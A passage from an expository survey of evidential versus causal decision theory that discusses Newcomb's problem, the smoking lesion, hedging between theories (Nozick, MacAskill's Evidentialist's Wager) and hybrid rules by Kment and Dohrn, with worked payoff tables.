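The assumption of correct models creates a different problem for EDT. In the lesion case, evidential agents abstain because their model matches the frequencies in a population where the lesion influenced who smoked. But the official has changed how people choose, and in Sjölander's lesion model, the lesion has no effect on smoking once everyone follows EDT. An evidential agent who knew this would no longer count smoking as evidence of the lesion, so she would smoke, and the two theories would tie at -178.

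Sjölander acknowledges a "touch of circularity" in requiring agents' models to match frequencies that their own choices will determine. He answers that the model comes first and leads to the choices, which may then turn out to fit it. But if the model leads everyone not to smoke, there will be no cancer rate among smokers for it to match.

### How the score changes in Newcomb's problem

The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory people follow, because the theory then affects what is in the box as well as what they choose. Let Δ be the amount by which adopting CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes. Causal agents always gain the extra $1,000, but they lose the million more often, so their average lead is

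1,000 - 1,000,000Δ

CDT therefore scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. Two predictors show how much this can vary:

| How the predictor works | Δ | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up people's education, and expects half to take one box | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Detects people's decision theory with 99% accuracy | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

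The first predictor could be very accurate in the existing population if people with certain degrees nearly always take both boxes. But making everyone follow EDT wouldn't change anyone's degree. So an agent who knows only how often the predictor is right can't tell which theory scores higher.

Agents may earn even more by following a theory that tells them to randomize. Suppose the predictor knows the probability with which people take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty only if that probability is above 50%. People who take both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million and will average $1,000,490.

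Sjölander's measure is reasonable for the official, who is choosing which theory to teach, but the agent is choosing which boxes to take. A causal theorist could teach children to take one box if predictors will later examine them, for the same reason that a causal agent would sign a contract before the prediction to take one box. Once the boxes are full, the theorist can still think that taking both is the better act. The score also depends on when the official teaches the theory. If people learn it after the predictor has filled the boxes, Δ is zero and CDT wins.

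The measure would also reward cooperation between strangers. Sjölander's model assumes that people act independently of each other, but we can apply the same measure to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier section, where each player gets 1 if everyone defects and 3 if everyone cooperates. A theory that recommends cooperation to everyone would score higher than one that recommends defection, even if no player's choice was evidence about anyone else's. Most evidential theorists would not accept that as a reason for an individual to cooperate. Sjölander's official changes everyone's rule at once, whereas an agent who intervenes on her own rule, as in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, changes other people's rules only if they are linked to hers.

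### Predictors that could exist

The size of Δ depends on how the predictor works, which most versions of Newcomb's problem don't specify. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that the debate has lasted 57 years because philosophers haven't described the problem concretely enough.

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction. Neal replies that the predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, not nearly perfect. Present-day methods could achieve this by finding statistical patterns in people's histories and measurements. In Neal's version, participants have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, and can change their minds. He rejects Spohn's suggestion that deliberation merely reveals a commitment the agent already had.

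Suppose such a predictor is right 60% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000, and taking both has an expected value of $401,000. Neal thinks a participant should clearly take both, since she can no longer change her history or what is in the box.

But a realistic predictor may also remove the disagreement between the theories. If a participant knows her exam grades and that the predictor used only those, she should take both boxes under EDT too. Neal excludes this case by requiring that nothing she knows about herself should much change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. So the theories disagree only if she can't reconstruct the prediction from what she knows.

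Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. He then appeals to functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a mind has the same experiences. On that view, the participant can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation, and CDT recommends taking one box for the reason given in the previous section. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best by choosing at random.

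Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version of the problem. He also thinks that the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting in a large election are more like his realistic cases, so a person who cares only about the outcome should defect and not vote. These conclusions are more plausible for ordinary people than for exact copies. Neal's argument about near-perfect predictors also depends on his stipulation that the participants are human, because a predictor might be able to prove what a simple computer program will do without simulating any experiences.

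### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A one-boxer can accept Neal's description of the realistic predictor and point out that people who take one box still leave with more money on average. Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells separates two versions of this argument. The first is that one-boxing has the higher expected return, and a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected return. Wells objects that "expected return" means evidential expected utility, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. The second is that one-boxers regularly end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose more rationally.

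Wells answers the second version with a problem in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be much richer, but only because they have blue eyes. Each could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor looks for some feature of people's brains that usually goes with taking one box, the one-boxers are rich because they have that feature.

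This comparison works best when the feature doesn't depend on how people reason. Wells points out that in his example, an agent who knows her eye color should take both boxes even under EDT, and arguments about decision theory can't change her eye color. But if the feature does depend on how she reasons, being persuaded early enough to take one box may give her the feature that the predictor looks for. In Sjölander's terms, Δ is zero in the first case and can be large in the second. Wells can reply that by the time she faces the boxes, she has no more control over the feature than over her eye color.

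Wells thinks that gaining wealth can still be a sign of choosing well if everyone has the same opportunities. He therefore looks for a fair problem in which EDT and CDT recommend different acts. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) likewise think that critics of EDT need a case other than Newcomb's problem. They agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but note that FDT, among other theories, also recommends taking one box.

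### A fair game in which EDT loses money

In Wells's problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, but she can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is pointless because it doesn't change what is inside.

A reliable predictor then forecasts whether she will pay, and controls a light:

| | Predicted to pay for the box | Predicted to take it for free |
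|---|---|---|
| Box contains the check | Light on half the time | Light always on |
| Box contains the bill | Light always off | Light on half the time |

She may look at the light before she decides. If she would rather not see it, she has to pay a fee of $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent follows EDT. If she sees that the light is on, paying for the box would mean that the predictor expected her to pay. The light is never on in that column unless the box contains the check, so she would be certain to gain $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the bill. The same method gives the other values:

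| What she has seen | Value of paying for the box | Value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | -$3,667 | -$4,000 |
| Nothing yet | -$2,000 | $1,000 |

She will want to pay for the box after seeing the light, whichever way it turns out, but before she looks, she hopes she won't. She foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000 each time she plays.

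A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents face the same coin toss, so worse opportunities don't explain the evidential agent's losses. Wells shows that the advice doesn't change when the predictor is only 99% reliable. According to Wells, Lewis had looked for a case that would turn the one-boxers' taunt against them and concluded that none existed.

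In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look inside the opaque box, an evidential agent would also pay to avoid looking, up to $799,000 if the predictor is 90% accurate. But unlike in this case, she would still end up richer than a causal agent, because the predictor would usually have given her the million.

Defenders of EDT can reply that the evidential agent loses money only because she can't commit herself in advance. If she could, she would look for free and bind herself to take the box without paying. Wells answers that the causal agent can't commit herself either but still makes a profit, so this inability doesn't explain why only the evidential agent loses.

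A better reply is to adopt updateless EDT, under which the agent doesn't update on the light. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so any rule that has her pay for it loses her $3,000 each time she pays. She therefore takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and earns as much as the causal agent. She still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But because she doesn't update, she also takes the box with the bomb in it, as an FDT agent does.

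## Should an agent who cannot choose between the theories combine them?

An agent who finds both theories partly convincing still has to act. She could give each some weight in her decision, or look for a single rule that uses evidence in some situations and causal effects in others.

### Nozick's weights

Nozick proposed weighing the theories in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, explain his reasoning by changing the amounts in Newcomb's problem. Someone completely confident in dominance would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar, while someone completely confident in Jeffrey's formula would take only the opaque box even if the transparent one held nearly a million. Nozick thought that much confidence in either principle was unreasonable.

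He therefore added the two expected utilities together. If w is the weight on EDT, then

Value of A = w · (EU of A under EDT) + (1 - w) · (EU of A under CDT)

According to *Nozick's Dilemma*, he also included symbolic utility, the value an act has because of what it stands for.

With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favors one box by $979,000 and CDT favors both by $1,000. The agent takes one box when

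979,000w > 1,000(1 - w)

or when w is above about 0.1%. If the transparent box holds x dollars instead of $1,000, she takes one box when x is below 980,000w. An agent who weighs the theories equally would therefore switch to both boxes once the transparent one held more than $490,000.

People's choices may well depend on the amounts because they doubt the story rather than their decision theory. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that one-boxers don't fully believe that their choice has no influence on the prediction. A causal agent who thought there was a 0.2% chance of such an influence would take one box too.

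The same formula applies to other cases. In this table, the evidential agent in the lesion case uses the population's frequencies as her own probabilities, and the one in the drug study uses the raw death rates:

| Case | Better under EDT | Better under CDT | Weight on EDT needed to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, by $979,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 | 0.1% |
| XOR blackmail | Pay, by $999,000 | Refuse, by $1,000 | 0.1% |
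| Smoking lesion | Abstain, by 383 | Smoke, by 10 | 2.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 | 33% |
| Drug study | Withhold the drug, by 9 points | Give the drug, by 7.5 points | 45% |

Giving each theory a weight doesn't solve the confounded treatment problem. A doctor who gives the raw death rates a weight of 40% will prescribe the right drug, but only because the correct figures happen to outweigh the wrong ones. If she starts with the right probabilities, the theories agree and the weights don't matter.

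An agent who gives EDT a weight above a third will cooperate with her copy. But she will also pay the blackmailer, and she will abstain from smoking in the lesion case unless she knows enough about herself to remove the correlation. With these figures, no single weight leads her both to smoke and to cooperate.

### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Nozick thought both theories have authority, and his weights measure how much each has. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, instead considers an agent who doesn't know which theory is correct, and argues about what follows if she should take that uncertainty into account. She could do so by using Nozick's formula with w as her confidence in EDT.

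MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, defend this kind of hedging with a pair of cases. Suppose a predictor never errs. In the first, the opaque box contains a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The transparent box contains a stick of gum. The agent's choice puts only the gum at stake under CDT, but a million lives under EDT.

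In the second case, the transparent box contains a million doses. If the predictor expected her to leave the transparent box, the opaque box contains another million doses and the gum. Only the gum is at stake under EDT, while a million lives are at stake under CDT. It seems right to take one box in the first case and two in the second, although EDT recommends taking one box in each case and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill and colleagues report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

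They also argue that only an agent who takes her uncertainty about the decision theories seriously has a reason to pay to resolve it. Suppose an agent facing a choice of this kind, with lives at stake, could pay $5 for a book that proves which theory is correct. Not buying it would seem reckless. But an evidential agent would do better to save the $5 and take one box immediately, and a causal agent would do better to save it and take both.

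In the 2016 paper, MacAskill claims that hedging makes sense of the common judgments that one should smoke in the lesion case but should not press Egan's psychopath button. Whether it does depends on the stakes. With the figures used earlier, an agent refuses to press if her confidence in EDT is above 8%, but she smokes only if it is below 2.5%. For her to smoke and also refuse to press, smoking would have to be worth more than about 32 to her, instead of 10.

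Hedging also leads to a regress. An agent who is unsure about EDT and CDT should presumably be unsure how to hedge between them, and then how to deal with that uncertainty. She might give some credence to the view that she should follow whichever theory she finds more likely. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge. They leave open whether people ought to hedge, and their main argument is about what follows if so.

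### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who hedges between EDT and CDT should usually follow EDT, even if she is fairly sure that CDT is correct. In their main example, a transparent box contains one dose of a cure, and an opaque box contains ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only the opaque box.

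An agent with only 1% confidence in EDT would take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. She would take one box only if the stakes under EDT were more than 11.25 times as high.

The universe may contain a vast number of people who reason much as she does and face similar choices. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they do too, and so that more lives are saved elsewhere. Because she is an altruist, EDT counts those lives in favor of taking one box. CDT does not, because her choice has no effect on what the others do. Suppose learning that she takes one box raises the probability that each of these people does the same by one percentage point. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, so 1,025 such people are enough to change her decision.

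There might also be people who tend to choose the opposite of what she does. MacAskill and colleagues think she has no reason to believe these people outnumber those who choose as she does, and that it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups canceled out. If the opposite group were larger, even an agent certain of EDT would take both boxes.

The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* uses XOR blackmail to object that EDT deserves no credence at all. A commenter replied that by this standard we might have to reject every decision theory. The blackmail case is still a problem for the wager, because an agent needs only 0.1% confidence in EDT to pay the blackmailer.

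The wager also magnifies the effect of confounding. If the doctor in the drug study uses the raw death rates as her evidential probabilities, she will count each patient of every doctor who reasons like her as another reason to withhold the drug. If she has 1% confidence in EDT, about 80 doctors with one patient each, whose decisions are perfectly correlated, are enough to outweigh the correct advice to give the drug.

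The wager helps with linked decisions, but only for altruists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives an agent who cares only about her own payoff no new reason to cooperate. An altruist who cares equally about both players would cooperate under CDT anyway, because with the payoffs used earlier, her cooperation raises their combined payoff by 2 whatever the copy does.

### Do the theories share a scale?

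All of these calculations add an evidential value to a causal one. If the two have no common unit, a weight of 0.1% has no definite meaning, because doubling every evidential value would have the same effect as doubling the weight on EDT. Moral philosophers face a similar difficulty when they try to compare how much is at stake under two moral theories.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that decision theories are easier to compare. Since EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities they use, a life saved is worth the same under either theory. This also gives Nozick's formula a common unit, but using the formula still requires a way to measure a theory's authority.

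MacAskill and colleagues show that this choice of scale doesn't guarantee that EDT will win by giving a case in which it doesn't. An agent can secure $10,000 for charity by taking a transparent box. An opaque box contains $20,000 for charity if a 99% accurate predictor expected her to leave the transparent one. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the money and gives it to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, but they remain $10,000 under CDT.

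This shows that the scale isn't always biased. But a convinced causal theorist can accept the common unit and still deny that the agent loses anything by passing up good news. To the theorist, the 8.8 lives differ in kind from the one life the agent can save by taking both boxes.

### Kment's hybrid rule

The philosopher Boris Kment combines the theories without asking the agent how confident she is in each. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, begins with a bet devised by Ahmed. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

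| | Past and laws determine that she keeps it down | Past and laws determine that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | -$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | -$10 |

She can't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays more in both columns, so under CDT, as philosophers usually state it, she should raise her arm. But if she raises it, she was determined to, and she loses $1, whereas she wins $1 if she keeps it down. The $10 and -$10 outcomes can't happen. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down, and concludes that dominance can fail even when an act has no effect on which state is actual.

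In another of Ahmed's cases, an agent is confident that a deterministic law, L, is true. She can assert L or deny it, and she gets 1 if what she says is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose L is true and she is going to assert it. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if she had denied L, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and her denial true. Reasoning like this makes denying L look at least as good as asserting it, however confident she is that L is true.

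Kment accepts that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. To evaluate an act, she should consider possible worlds in which she does it and all these facts are as they actually are. If the facts rule the act out, there are no such worlds. CDT then uses the worlds most similar to the actual one, where some of these facts differ. Kment instead tells her to evaluate each act on the assumption that the facts allow it.

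Write D for the claim that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and ◊A for the claim that they allow act A. Kment's rule is then

U(A) = P(D | ◊A) · (EU of A under EDT, given D) + P(not D | ◊A) · (EU of A under CDT, given not D)

EDT appears in the formula because, if the facts determine her choice, they allow A only if she does A. Assuming that the facts allow A is therefore the same as conditioning on her doing A. The weights are ordinary beliefs about the world, and both terms average the values of the same outcomes, so the two terms are already on a common scale.

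In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who is certain that the facts determine her choice takes one box, as under EDT. If she is certain that they don't, she takes both boxes, as under CDT. If she is unsure and thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, she takes one box as long as she is more than about 0.2% confident that the facts determine her choice.

An agent who is certain that the facts give one of her choices a 99.99% chance takes both boxes, but if she becomes certain that they determine it completely, she takes one. Critics may find this sudden change implausible. Kment replies that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible, and that she can infer much more about the box from this assumption when she is certain that the facts determine her choice. This explains the change, but critics may reject the assumption.

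Joyce's response to a bet like Ahmed's is that an agent whose choice is determined isn't really choosing, so she should deliberate as if her choice were not determined. Kment objects that she would then make a terrible bet. Suppose she is almost certain of determinism. She can bet on it, which pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, or bet against it, which loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. If she sets determinism aside, she will bet against it to win a dollar.

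Kment's rule solves the copy problem for deterministic programs, which will cooperate. A person who thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate with an exact copy if she is more than 50% confident that the unaffected facts determine her choice. But if she is certain that they don't determine it, she will defect even against a copy that almost always matches her. The rule therefore makes cooperation depend on whether determinism is true, even though the similarity of the two agents seems more important.

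The rule doesn't remove confounding. If an agent is certain that the facts determine whether she smokes, and can't detect the lesion's influence, she abstains as she would under EDT. Likewise, if the doctor who half-noticed that a patient was pale believed in determinism, she would withhold a helpful drug.

### Dohrn's test for misleading correlations

Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, keeps the evidential formula but changes the probabilities when a test shows that they would mislead the agent. A feature of her situation fails the test if it meets three conditions:

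- Her act has no causal influence on it.
- Its probability, given one act, differs from its probability given another.
- It matters to how much she values the outcome.

Dohrn's example, taken from Price, has the same structure as the smoking lesion case. A bodily state disposes a man to eat chocolate and later gives him a migraine, but the chocolate is harmless. EDT gives the state a higher probability when evaluating eating chocolate than when evaluating abstaining. He knows this difference between his options isn't real, so it shouldn't affect his choice.

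Dohrn tells him to replace the two probabilities with a single "fictive" one, for this decision only. By default it is their average. Suppose a migraine is worth -100 and chocolate 1, and he has a 90% chance of a migraine if he eats chocolate and 20% if he abstains:

| | Eat chocolate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EDT | -89 | -20 |
| Dohrn's rule, with 55% for both | -54 | -55 |

He therefore eats the chocolate. Egan's button is different because pressing it would kill the agent if he is a psychopath. He uses the same probability of being a psychopath for both acts, but that probability is now high enough that he does not press the button.

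Dohrn's rule gives the right advice in the drug study. Among patients in the records, 80% of those who got the drug had bad vitals, compared with 20% of the rest. The doctor's choice can't affect vitals taken beforehand, so she uses the average, 50%, for both options. This gives the same risks as back-door adjustment. If nurses took the vitals after the drug, the vitals don't meet the first condition. She then leaves the probabilities unchanged and correctly withholds the drug.

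But the average matches the true rate of bad vitals only because half of the patients in the study got the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors gave a different drug to 100 of 1,000 patients, and that 80 of those 100 were ill, compared with 18 of the other 900. The drug cuts the death rate of the ill by 20 percentage points but kills 5% of the healthy, so a doctor who can't tell which patients are ill should use it only if more than 20% of them are. The average of 80% and 2% is 41%, so a doctor who relies on the average gives the drug. But only 9.8% of the patients are ill, so the drug will kill more people than it saves.

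She could avoid this mistake by using the overall rate, as adjustment does. Dohrn considers that option but rejects it as a general rule, because it would lead someone who thinks he is probably not a psychopath to press Egan's button. Dohrn requires only that the probabilities be equal across the acts, so the agent may depart from the average, for example to avoid a disastrous risk. The rule therefore removes the misleading difference between the acts but does not always give the right probability. The agent must also know what her act can influence, which is the causal knowledge that Shpitser said EDT could not express.

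In the copy problem, an agent can't causally influence her copy's choice, but that choice is correlated with her own and affects her payoff, so it meets all three conditions. She must then give it the same probability whether she cooperates or defects, which makes defecting better by 1. For the same reason, Dohrn recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer would object to the test because it treats a copy's choice like a bodily state that stays the same however the agent reasons.
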